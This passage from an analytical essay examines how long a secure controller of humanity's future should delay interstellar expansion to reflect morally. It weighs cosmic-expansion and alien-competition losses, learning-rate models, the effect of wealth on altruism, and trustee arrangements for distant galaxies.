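The early group would keep the Local Group and some galaxies just beyond it, but these make up only about 3 parts in a billion of the volume that the faster ships could reach. The faster ships would overtake a group with a ten-year head start after about 235 light years, a tiny fraction of the Milky Way's width.

A latecomer weakens the first mover's advantage only if its ships are faster and nobody stops it from building them. A group that had used its lead to take over the solar system could prevent the second launch. If both groups' ships are already as fast as physics allows, the head start is permanent.

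The early group might also upgrade its ships. If it learned how to build the faster ships when its rival launched them, it could radio the design to its own settlers. The message would reach the leading settlers when they were 19 million light years out and the rival was still about 190,000 light years behind. They could then launch faster ships and stay ahead. Overtaking therefore works best against settlers who cannot copy the better design.

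### Secure and insecure controllers

A controller that can stop all launches doesn't have to compete in any of these races. It can let its industry grow as slowly as it likes, and by waiting it loses only the resources that move out of reach as space expands or that stars burn up.

A controller whose power is insecure also risks losing everything to a rival while it waits. If there is a 1% chance each year that a rival takes everything and uses it in ways the controller considers worthless, the expected loss is 1% a year, which is 50 million times the loss from cosmic expansion.

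An impartial maximizer loses little if a rival reaches the galaxies first and uses them nearly as well. Careful thought might also be worth some lost territory. If it raised the value achieved in each galaxy from 3% to 50% of the best possible, the controller could give up 94% of its galaxies and break even.

But in Shulman's example, a power that launches a year after an equal rival loses more than 99.9% of its share, so even that improvement would not make up for the delay. A power in such a race would do better to seek an agreement to divide the galaxies before anyone launches, if both sides could verify and enforce it.

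### How much a delay loses to aliens

Ord offers a rough formula for the loss to alien civilizations that arise D light years apart on average, expand at a fraction f of the speed of light, and permanently hold whatever they reach first. He had in mind the physicist Jay Olson's model of expanding civilizations. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) compares their growth to that of bubbles that appear at random places and spread in all directions.

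If two neighbors set out at the same time, they meet halfway, so each controls a region with a radius of about D/2. If one leaves a year late, its front is f light years behind where it would have been. The two sides are closing the gap together, so their meeting point moves by only half that distance, or f/2. The radius therefore shrinks by (f/2) ÷ (D/2) = f/D. Volume shrinks about three times as fast in proportion, which gives

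yearly loss ≈ 3f/D

If D is a billion light years and f is close to 1, a year's delay loses about one part in 300 million. That is around 17 times the loss from cosmic expansion, but three centuries of delay would lose only about one part in a million.

Two fronts that start D light years apart meet after T = D/(2f) years, so the same formula gives a yearly loss of 3/(2T). The loss therefore depends on how long the controller has before it meets its neighbors, and a slow neighbor close by can cause as large a yearly loss as a fast one far away.

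### How far away the neighbors might be

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the best-known estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the regions it controls and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

Their argument starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early in the universe's history. If life must get through n very unlikely stages, or "hard steps", to reach our level, the chance that it has done so by a given time grows as the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Many small stars will outlive the Sun by trillions of years, so on this model nearly all advanced life should appear long after us.

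Grabby aliens would explain why we are so early. If they will soon fill the universe, a young civilization like ours can appear only before they arrive. The evidence that they spread fast is that astronomers see no sign of them. If they spread slowly, we would probably see huge regions that they had changed. If they spread at more than about half the speed of light, they would arrive not long after their light did, so they would already control most of the places from which anyone could see them.

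Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At their figure of about 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a cube 3.26 billion light years on each side), the smallest territory would be about 460 million light years across and the largest about 3 billion. If we use these widths as stand-ins for D and assume expansion at half the speed of light, the yearly loss is one part in 300 million for the smallest territory and one part in 2 billion for the largest.

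Their meeting times imply a similar loss. They expect our descendants to meet aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, which implies a loss of between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion for each year of delay. These times are for the nearest neighbor's arrival, so they probably overstate the loss along the rest of the border.

### Disagreement over the model

Critics have mostly attacked the hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues from the shared history of life and Earth's surface that the evolution of beings like us may have been more predictable than the model implies. It presents this as a testable alternative and does not claim to refute the model. Hanson's post *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* reports a similar objection from the astronomer David Kipping. Kipping also suggests a simpler explanation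 for why we are early: planets around small red stars may not be habitable.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) argues that if aliens have filled most of the universe but not our part of it, our surroundings are unusual. That is hard to reconcile with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, by Tristan Cook, shows that how many grabby civilizations we should expect within our reach depends heavily on how we reason from our own existence. The self-indication assumption favors theories with more observers like us, and makes it almost certain that many grabby civilizations are within our reach. The self-sampling assumption favors theories on which we are typical of some wider group. If that group is civilizations that have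 not yet expanded, Cook finds about an 85% chance that no grabby civilizations are within our reach. This result is sensitive to whether planets around longer-lived stars can support advanced life. Hanson disputes part of Cook's critique in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, and philosophers disagree about which assumption is right.

Cook describes two possible universes in detail. One fits our observations especially well and produces about 7,000 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe. The other produces about 150, and a civilization from Earth could control much more there. If each civilization has an equal share of the volume, neighbors are about 5 billion light years apart in the first universe and 17 billion in the second.

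*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) leaves out the hard steps. Its model has only the rate at which galaxies produce self-spreading technology, the speed at which that technology spreads, and the earliest time it can start. If it spreads at almost the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion producing it would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. At a tenth of light speed, it would take about one in a million. The model does not show that any galaxy has produced such technology, but one version of the self-indication assumption favors a universe that is about 63% full.

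The table puts these estimates into Ord's formula, using the width of an average territory for D.

| Estimate | f | D (billion light years) | Lost per year | Lost in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's illustration | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Hanson and colleagues, small territories | 0.5 | 0.46 | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Hanson and colleagues, large territories | 0.5 | 3 | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 7 million |
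| Center on Long-Term Risk, 7,000 civilizations | 0.8 | 4.9 | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 7 million |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 150 civilizations | 0.85 | 17.5 | 1 in 7 billion | 1 in 23 million |
| Kipping, half-full universe | 1 | 19 | 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 21 million |

In the last two rows, civilizations are so far apart that the expansion of space would separate many of them before they met, so aliens add little to what a controller would lose without them. The figures are averages, and a latecomer surrounded by older civilizations would lose a larger share. If its territory were half as wide as the average, it would lose twice the average share.

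Alien civilizations could still take most of what a controller might have had. In the universe with 7,000 civilizations, one that started from Earth would end up with only about 0.1% of the region it could otherwise affect. Leaving 300 years sooner would barely help, because it would enlarge its territory by about one part in 7 million. Sandberg suggests aiming for galaxies at about the expected distance between civilizations, because closer ones are few and will probably still be unclaimed later, while aliens are likely to have taken the more distant ones already.

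### Neighbors close enough to matter

Aliens would make the loss from a delay of centuries large only if they were very close. For a year's delay to lose one part in a million, civilizations expanding at nearly the speed of light would have to be about 3 million light years apart, roughly the distance to Andromeda. At that range, the formula is unreliable because the result depends heavily on where individual galaxies are.

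It would also be strange if so many neighbors existed and none had arrived. At nearly light speed, they could cross 3 million light years in little more than 3 million years, so all of them would have had to leave very recently. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes traveling at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of about 2.6 million galaxies if they had left 2 billion years ago. If expanding civilizations are that common, regions they haven't reached should be very rare, though our existence may show only that we live in one.

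Aliens might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that the lack of galaxies visibly transformed by aliens doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. If aliens spread this way, the empty sky isn't evidence that they must expand fast. But in the grabby aliens model, halving the expansion speed also halves the distance between civilizations, so they meet just as soon and a year's delay loses the same share.

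The least favorable figures that Hanson and colleagues report come from a version of the model with fast expansion and twelve hard steps. In the unluckiest 1% of cases, a civilization meets its nearest neighbor within 6 million years. Even then, a year's delay would lose at most about one part in 4 million, and 300 years about one part in 13,000. A rival on Earth would be a stronger reason to hurry if it had more than a one-in-4-million chance each year of taking everything.

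## How long waiting pays

A controller that decides to wait should stop waiting when another year would lose more value than it adds. The right time to stop depends on how fast the controller learns and how dangerous waiting is.

In an EA Forum post, *With the Future of the World in Your Hands, Think for 6.77 Years!* (2025), Dawn Drescher uses a simple model to estimate when that point comes in decisions that might determine the whole future. The chance of choosing well, p, starts at p₀ and climbs toward a ceiling, P. The gap between p and the ceiling shrinks by the same proportion each year:

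p(t) = P − (P − p₀) × e^(−kt)

The learning rate, k, is easier to picture as a half-life, the time the controller takes to do half of all the learning it will ever do. A half-life of ten years makes k about 0.07. Drescher thinks this would be a very optimistic estimate of how fast AI safety research has progressed over the past decade.

In Drescher's version, a wrong choice loses as much as a right one wins. The version below gives a right choice the value V and a wrong choice nothing, which fits a controller that might fill the galaxies with something worthless. Each year of waiting also removes a fraction d of the expected value, so that after t years

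expected value = V × p(t) × e^(−dt)

Waiting pays as long as p is growing by a larger proportion each year than d. Bostrom notes that Damon Binder found the same rule in 2021 for launching superintelligence. The best moment comes when the two rates are equal:

k(P − p₀)e^(−kt) = d × [P − (P − p₀)e^(−kt)]

Collecting the exponential terms and taking logarithms gives the best waiting time:

t = (1/k) × ln[(k + d)(P − p₀) ÷ (dP)]

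If the answer is negative, the controller should launch at once.

V cancels out again, because larger stakes raise the gain and the loss from waiting by the same factor. The stakes matter only when the loss from waiting is fixed. Drescher gives the example of someone who gives up a salary of $50,000 a year to think about a bet that will win or lose $1 million. The best length of time to think is 3.3 years. For a $10 million bet, the same formula gives about 36 years, because the salary given up each year stays the same.

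The table assumes that the controller starts with a 50% chance of choosing well, could eventually reach 95%, and does half of its learning in ten years.

| Annual cost of waiting (d) | Best wait | Chance of choosing well at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 billion | 273 years | 95% |
| 0.01% | 84 years | 95% |
| 0.1% | 51 years | 94% |
| 2% | 11 years | 74% |
| 5% | 1.8 years | 55% |
| 7% | None | 50% |

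These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how fast a controller would learn or how good its judgment could become. The first row counts only the galaxies that move out of reach, using a rate derived from Ord's figure for the size of the reachable universe.

Even in that row, nearly all the benefit comes early. The chance of choosing well reaches 94.9% after 84 years, and the other 189 years add only about a tenth of a percentage point. The extra wait is still worthwhile because it loses only one part in 26 million of the reachable galaxies.

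### The risks that set the limit

The yearly risks of waiting add together. Suppose the controller faces a 0.05% chance each year of a catastrophe, a 0.03% chance of overthrow and a 0.02% chance that something corrupts its values. The total is 0.1%, and the best wait is 51 years. If delaying cosmic expansion lost nothing, the best wait would be about a minute and a half longer.

Any realistic estimate of these risks is so much larger than the cosmic loss that the risks alone determine how long to wait.

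When the annual loss from waiting is small, halving it lengthens the best wait by about one half-life of learning, which is ten years in this example. Cutting the annual loss from 0.1% to 2 in 10 billion, a factor of 5 million, makes the best wait only about five times as long.

Only risks that launching would remove belong in d. A pandemic that might kill everyone on Earth counts, because probes that had already left would survive it. A coup counts if the probes leave with instructions that can't be changed. If they keep taking orders from Earth, much of that danger remains after launch.

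Corrupted values are harder to guard against, because a controller whose judgment had gone wrong might believe its reflection was going well. Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) separates two ways this corruption could happen. A flaw in the reflection process might distort it from within, or outsiders might manipulate it, perhaps with persuasive AI. If either would make the eventual choice worthless, a 0.1% yearly chance of it shortens the worthwhile wait as much as a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction.

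A controller can also work on making the wait safer. If waiting reduces expected value by 2% a year, the controller can expect at most 59% of V. Lowering that annual loss to 0.1% would raise the figure to 89%, but lowering it from 0.01% to almost nothing would add only about one percentage point. A controller in a dangerous position should therefore probably work on its own security first, and turn to moral philosophy in earnest once waiting is safer.

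The formula assumes the annual loss from waiting stays constant, but it might fall. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk to humanity's survival is high now but will become very low if we get through the present period. Suppose the annual risk is 5% for ten years and one in 100,000 after that. A controller that expected the 5% risk to continue would launch after 1.8 years, with an expected value of 51% of V. If it waited the full ten years, it would have a 39% chance of losing everything, but it could then think for another century at very little risk. Its expected value would be 58% of V. A high risk today is therefore a weaker reason to launch if the controller has good grounds to expect the risk to fall.

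The losses from waiting might also grow. Bostrom warns that AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons, enable huge swarms of drones or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around then, they are more likely to rise than fall.

Drescher's title comes from a case where the cost of thinking is missed economic growth, which starts at 8% a year and accelerates toward an economic singularity in 2047. The best length of time to think is 6.77 years, less than a third of the 22 years available, although Drescher concludes that people should use nearly all of the calm period before growth explodes. If growth stayed at 8%, the best length in the same model would be about nine years, so the coming acceleration is a reason to stop sooner.

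### How much calendar time reflection needs

Some early proposals for a long reflection assumed that people would need thousands of years to think. If half of the learning took 1,000 years and the cosmic loss were the only loss from delay, the best wait would be about 20,600 years. But if the annual risk were above 0.06%, it would be best not to wait at all. A 10,000-year reflection would be best only if the total annual loss were about one in 3 million, and it is hard to see how any controller could make itself that secure.

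AI could make this problem much smaller. Aldred reports that people in private discussions have taken seriously the possibility that the reflection would last "just weeks", because very fast AI systems would do most of the thinking. Calendar time would then be a poor measure of how much thought had gone into it. The discussions are unpublished, so outsiders cannot examine the reasoning.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a less extreme compression of technological progress. In their conservative scenario, once AI systems collectively match the world's human researchers, total research effort grows about fivefold a year for ten years, or 10 million-fold in all. Progress speeds up far less than that, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Even so, their basic model gives more than 300 years of progress, at today's rate, in a decade.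 After allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

They expect the largest gains in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller gains where researchers must wait for experiments. Moral philosophy does not need experiments, so it might be among the faster fields. A tenfold speedup would shorten a half-life of ten years to one year. The last column of the next table shows the results for a half-life of one week.

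| Annual cost of waiting | Half-life of 10 years | Half-life of 1 year | Half-life of 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 billion | 273 years | 31 years | 36 weeks |
| 0.1% | 51 years | 8 years | 14 weeks |
| 2% | 11 years | 4 years | 10 weeks |
| 5% | 1.8 years | 2.8 years | 8 weeks |
| 7% | None | 2.4 years | 8 weeks |

Faster thinking shortens the best wait for a patient controller but can lengthen it for an impatient one. At an annual loss of 5%, the best wait rises from 1.8 to 2.8 years when the half-life falls from ten years to one, because the controller then learns enough in each year of thought to justify the risk. The best wait is longest, at 4.3 years, when the half-life is about four years. Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence show the same pattern.

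With a ten-year half-life, the patient controller in the top row waits 271 years longer than one that loses 5% a year by waiting. The difference falls to 28 years with a one-year half-life and to 28 weeks with a one-week half-life. If AI made reflection that fast, an elderly ruler and an ageless impartial maximizer might wait almost equally long.

This holds only if both want the answer. If a ruler does not care about moral questions, moral reflection leaves p₀ equal to P, so the formula gives a wait of zero however fast the AI can think. The same ruler might be willing to wait eight weeks for advice on staying in power.

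### When people have to keep up

AI may finish its reasoning long before people are ready to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human learning, conversation and institutions would not speed up along with research. They compare the result to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If that century's events had happened ten times as fast, John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum during the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier.

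A coalition of governments that had to study, debate and approve the AI's conclusions might take five years, even if the AI had reached them in a month, and making the AI faster would not shorten that wait. At a loss rate of 5% a year, five years would remove 22% of the expected value. The delay could still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of choosing well from 50% to more than 90%.

The controller could avoid the delay by letting AI make the decision. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The blogger requires that the systems first be aligned, coherent and well tested. The controller would then spend its waiting time testing them.

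Such tests would be difficult because a controller that does not know the right moral theory cannot directly check whether the AI has found it. The controller could look for inconsistencies or see whether separately built systems agree, but systems trained in similar ways might make the same mistake. A comment on Aldred's list suggests that most people could not fully understand many of the relevant questions, perhaps even with help from AI.

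### Where the model is weakest

The model assumes that learning slows smoothly, but it might stall. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, describes AI models that keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training. Tillman thinks this probably works best where small steps forward are easy to recognize, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. He expects it to spread to other fields as AI gets better at noticing subtle differences in quality. In ethics, people disagree even about what counts as progress, so a thousand times more computing power might produce longer arguments without better conclusions.

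A perfectly safe controller that waited 200 years after it had stopped learning would lose only one part in 25 million of the reachable galaxies. If each year of waiting lost 0.1% of the expected value, the same delay would lose 18% of it. As with safety tests on a new AI system, the controller would do better to use evidence to decide when to stop waiting than to fix a date. Bostrom cautions that this works only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision in response to the evidence.

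Nobody knows the ceiling, P, either. The formula depends only on the ratio of the starting value, p₀, to P. If the controller's plan starts at 3% of the best feasible value and could reach 50%, the best wait at an annual loss of 5% is about 12 years instead of 1.8. A controller that believes it starts at 90%, with a ceiling of 95%, should not wait at all if the annual loss is 2% and the half-life is ten years. If the cosmic loss were the only loss, the same controller should still wait about 241 years. Overconfidence therefore does the most damage when waiting is risky, because it can lead the controller to skip the thinking that would have revealed the mistake.

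Waiting looks better if a wrong choice would be worse than nothing, for example because it filled galaxies with suffering. Drescher's original version covers this case by assuming that a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains. With the same starting chance of 50% and a ten-year half-life, the best wait is about 12.5 years at an annual loss of 5%. At 7% it is about ten years, compared with no wait if a wrong choice were worth nothing. The patient controller's wait rises only from 273 years to 284.

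Reflection might also have no fixed endpoint. Another comment on Aldred's list argues that if there is no objective moral truth, small changes in how people reflect could lead them to quite different conclusions, and some people might never feel finished. The model would then lack a clear ceiling, because the controller would first have to decide which way of reflecting to trust.

A long wait also gives values time to drift. The people who finish the reflection may want something that those who began it would have rejected, and each group could think the other mistaken. A controller that counted all such change as failure, and put its chance at 0.5% a year, should wait no more than about 28 years even if it faced no other danger. But a controller that began the reflection because it doubted its own values cannot count every change as failure. It would need some way to tell whether its successors'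 values had changed because they had learned something.

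## Whether vast wealth would make a self-interested controller patient

A ruler who doesn't care about moral questions has no reason to wait for the answers, but great wealth might make such a ruler care. Once the ruler had every cure, palace and pleasure it wanted, billions of galaxies would be left over, and it might use them to do good even if its wish to do so was faint. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill reports meeting a surprising number of people who are optimistic about even a single world ruler. They expect people to converge on the best understanding of ethics and to act on it. MacAskill doubts this, and also doubts that abundance would lead people to do good by leaving them with only altruistic wants to satisfy.

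### How spending could shift

*Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the fuller version of the argument from abundance. Most people have both personal and altruistic wants, and the benefit of spending more on the personal ones usually levels off sooner. As people get richer, an extra dollar should therefore eventually do more for their altruistic wants than for their personal ones.

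Suppose someone values personal spending of s dollars at ln(s), so that one more dollar adds about 1/s. A dollar spent on others always adds 1/1,000,000. Personal spending adds more per dollar until it reaches $1 million, so the person spends every dollar after that on others.

| Wealth | Spent on self | Spent on others | Share spent on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $500,000 | None | 0% |
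| $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $10 million | $1 million | $9 million | 90% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $999 million | 99.9% |

With weaker altruism, the shift still happens, but at a higher level of wealth. If a dollar spent on others added a thousandth as much, personal spending would stop at $1 billion instead of $1 million, and someone with $1 trillion would still give away 99.9%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that advanced AI could make decision-makers millions or even billions of times richer than they are today, so on this model even very weak altruism would be enough for them to give away most of their wealth.

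The model makes the strong assumption that altruism never levels off. With $1 billion, the person in the table gets 999 units of value from giving and only about 14 from personal spending. They would live on a single dollar if that made their giving 1.4% more effective. Hardly anyone is like this, so most people's altruism probably levels off too. If it levels off before their personal wants do, extra wealth may never produce the shift.

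### Selfish wants that keep growing

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of the argument. They expect that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to whichever wants level off most slowly as resources grow. But selfish aims can also be linear, meaning that each additional unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Someone might want an ever-growing number of blissful copies of themselves, or of shrines to their own image, even knowing that the shrines benefit nobody else.

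Suppose the person in the table also likes shrines, and each dollar spent on them always adds 1/900,000. Other personal spending now stops at $900,000, and every dollar after that goes to shrines. Other people get nothing, however rich the person becomes, even though the wish to help them is 90% as strong as the wish for shrines. If the pleasure of each new shrine gradually fell to zero, the person would eventually spend additional money on helping others instead.

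Some desires depend on comparison with a rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who want more galaxy-sized art installations than their competitors have. Two such rulers could use up enormous regions of space trying to outdo each other, even though halving both collections would not change who had more. This competition is a danger when several powers share control, but a sole controller would already have the largest collection.

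A controller might also want every galaxy to follow its religion or political program. This desire could be as unlimited as the wish for shrines without being selfish. A controller that was sure of its program would see no need to check whether it was right.

No one knows how common impartial aims would be among people with unlimited wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, very roughly, that altruists might be ten times as common among people with linear aims as in the whole population. By that estimate, if one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the relevant kind, such altruists would still make up only one in 100 of those who wanted the distant galaxies.

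Linear selfish aims can still make a controller patient. Like the ageless emperor who wanted galaxies for private enjoyment, a ruler who wanted as many blissful copies as possible, and didn't mind when they lived, might wait as long as an impartial maximizer would. But the ruler would spend the time researching its own pleasure. A universe of happy copies could be very valuable on some moral views, but it would be worth much less if variety mattered or if the copies relied on digital servants with bad lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill see the danger of such servants in any future built on self-interest.

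### What billionaires' giving shows

Billionaires offer some evidence about whether people become more generous once they can easily afford everything they need. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Across the whole population, the share of wealth that people give is barely correlated with how wealthy they are, and within rich countries the correlation may be negative.

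The 6% figure depends on the assumed return on wealth. Billionaires give away 0.3% of their wealth a year, which is about 3% of their income if the return is 10% a year and about 12% if it is 2.5%. These shares are all far below what the simple model predicts for a billionaire with even modest linear altruism. Billionaires have far more wealth than they personally need, but as a group they have not given away most of their income.

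But the figure doesn't show that their personal wants are unlimited. Billionaires probably reinvest much of the other $750 billion instead of spending it on themselves, and some may plan to leave it to charity when they die. Founders may also hold shares to keep control of their companies. A controller that behaved the same way would keep most of its galaxies unused. That would look like waiting, though the controller might not be trying to learn anything in the meantime.

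A group total is also weak evidence about any one person. The same $50 billion could come from every billionaire giving 6% of their income, or from a few giving nearly everything and the rest giving nothing. A sole controller might be someone who would give nearly everything or someone who would give nothing.

Billionaires may be unusually fond of accumulating wealth, since that fondness helps people become billionaires. If so, their giving understates how much an ordinary person would give away with the same money. Their giving might still be a reasonable guide to a controller's behavior, because someone who gains secure power over the whole world is also likely to be unusually fond of having more. But even the richest billionaire owns a tiny part of one planet, and nobody has observed how people behave with a billion times as much.

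Moorhouse and MacAskill say the giving figures only "weakly" suggest that vastly greater wealth would not much increase the share people spend on altruism. They add that advanced technology would create new ways to spend money on oneself.

### A controller with nothing left to want

Suppose instead that the controller's wants do level off, and the Milky Way satisfies it. It could leave the use of every other galaxy undecided for a million years and lose nothing it cares about, so it would seem to be an ideal guardian for a long reflection.

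A self-interested controller would lose almost nothing by waiting, but it would also gain nothing from the reflection that waiting allows. Small pressures could therefore decide whether it waits. An ally might ask for a few thousand galaxies as a reward, an adviser might suggest a grand launch to mark an anniversary, or the controller might get tired of policing launches.

A controller that cares slightly about the other galaxies has only slightly more reason to wait. Suppose that an ageless controller would give up at most 1% of its own welfare to have them all used in the best possible way, and that a century of thought would raise the expected value of their use from 3% of the best possible to 50%. An impartial maximizer would value the future almost 17 times as much after that improvement. To the mostly selfish controller, the improvement is worth 47% of 1%, or about 0.5% of its own welfare.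 If enforcing a ban on launches made enemies and added a 0.01% yearly chance of a fatal coup, the expected loss from waiting a century would be about 1% of its welfare, so the controller would lift the ban.

Small pressures can also favor waiting. If a launch needs years of work and the consent of several institutions, while waiting needs no action, an indifferent controller will probably wait. People who want a long reflection might therefore achieve a good deal by making delay the default, without persuading the controller to care. But the default would last only until someone with influence wanted the galaxies enough to change it.

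### Whether the people in charge would take their time

In a 2024 EA Forum discussion about whether work on AI welfare could improve the long-run future, one participant described a small group of people who control obedient AI systems, dictate what happens to the cosmos, and let vast numbers of AIs suffer because they never consider them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI strategy and governance, argued that such a careless decision was unlikely.

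Stein-Perlman agreed that this was possible but thought it would be "very weird". The people choosing the values would have to be very rushed, or choose wrongly despite having plenty of time to consult superintelligent advisers, and Stein-Perlman found both unlikely. Stein-Perlman also had a related hunch that no unwise agent would settle the question thoughtlessly, but said it was hard to explain.

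A reply asked readers to imagine the Trump administration, or a coalition of governments led by the United States, suddenly having to decide what to do with the cosmos. Its author hoped they would be thoughtful but was not confident they would be. Real leaders would probably not pause for a long reflection without a lot of persuasion, even though doing so might seem obvious to effective altruists, who think very differently from most people. The author expected leaders to think hard by ordinary standards, but much less carefully than the stakes required. This forecast relied partly on a contact close to national security who had been gauging interest in the idea, and outsiders cannot check that evidence.

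The reply is probably by Will Aldred, but the evidence is circumstantial. Its author mentions having written before about the long reflection and the governance of superintelligent AI, the subjects of Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List*. On LessWrong, another discussion site, a user called _will_ claims to have written that list and, like the reply's author, worries that AI systems might be bad at philosophy even if they are superhuman at almost everything else.

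Both sides relied mainly on intuition and had somewhat different situations in mind. Stein-Perlman's argument is stronger for a secure controller with years to spare, and the reply's is stronger for a government that gains power suddenly or still has rivals. Neither deals fully with a controller that has time and excellent advisers but never asks them what it should want. Another participant raised this case, pointing out that an AI built to do what its users intend would help such a controller carry out its existing plans without questioning them.

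In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to think this would be common. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. Most people would also be wary of where unlimited reflection might lead. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of moral thought, they would no longer see why their partner's interests should count for more than a stranger's, but they would probably still buy the present.

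Even a controller that does ask its advisers may not act on good arguments. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, a controller might avoid learning anything that would require it to give up what it enjoys. If they don't, it might accept the advisers' conclusions but ignore them, much as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

### Dividing near space from far

A controller that wants only nearby resources could let others decide what to do with the rest. In one of Forethought's examples, most people use the Milky Way for a common-sense utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians gets all the other reachable galaxies. Each group then has a future close to the best possible by its own standards. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that humans keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while morally reflective AI systems decide how to use what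 remains.

The utilitarians would give up very little. If each year of delay loses three galaxies, an impartial maximizer would lose about as much by giving up the Milky Way as by waiting four months, or somewhat more because the Milky Way is larger than most galaxies. Even giving up all 55 galaxies of the Local Group would be about as large a loss as waiting 18 years.

Differences in patience and attitudes to risk make the bargain easier. People who want benefits soon could take the resources near Earth, and those who don't mind waiting could take galaxies that ships will need millions or billions of years to reach. Aliens might already have settled a distant galaxy, so such claims suit groups willing to take risks.

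The division works much less well if the controller's aims are linear. A ruler who wants as many shrines as possible also wants the distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect two groups with linear aims to gain little from trading, unless they find a use of the same resources that nearly satisfies both. For instance, if one group wanted only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they might agree to create minds that were both blissful and wise.

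People who are happy with nearby space may still object to what others do far away. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that most would not tolerate giant torture chambers in other galaxies, and that many might be horrified by a vast population of barely happy minds, even if some moral theory recommended it. The two sides would therefore need to agree on limits to what can be done in the distant galaxies before dividing them.

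### What would hold the controller to the deal

Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, which would help groups that don't trust one another. But a contract needs an enforcer, and a controller with secure sole power could overrule any enforcer it had not already made independent. It might keep a promise to give away other galaxies because it didn't want them, but its wants could change, or a successor could want more. Forethought warns that many groups might start to value resources linearly once their more limited wants were satisfied.

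People who want the deal should therefore make it while the future controller still needs something from them. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that an early bargain could satisfy many people with few resources, because they still lack goods they want badly but only in limited amounts. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear and much harder to satisfy. For example, a state that needed allies to gain power might agree to give up any claim beyond the Local Group in return for their support.

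The allies would need more than the state's signature, so before its power became secure, they could insist on jointly run AI systems that inspected spacecraft and blocked any launch to another galaxy unless independent trustees consented. The state could then securely control nearby space without ever fully controlling the rest. This arrangement would also lock in part of the outcome early, so a badly written rule about who could consent might be as hard to correct as a bad launch.

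Giving the distant galaxies to trustees is more promising than having the controller pledge to leave their use undecided. That pledge would rely on the controller to keep protecting something it didn't value. Trustees who cared about the distant galaxies would gain from reflection, so they would have their own reason to wait. They could put their share beyond the controller's reach by launching probes that nobody could recall, but they would then lose the time for reflection that the deal was meant to protect.

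Trustees who care about the distant galaxies would also be vulnerable to threats. In an example from the Forethought essay, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over resources. A controller of nearby space could similarly threaten to send out ships that would fill galaxies with misery. The power to stop the ships might protect the trustees, but formal ownership of the galaxies would not.

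The choice of trustees matters too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that when only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view. A controller that picked the trustees by itself would probably pick people who agreed with it, so its allies would do better to demand a say in choosing the trustees as part of the original bargain.
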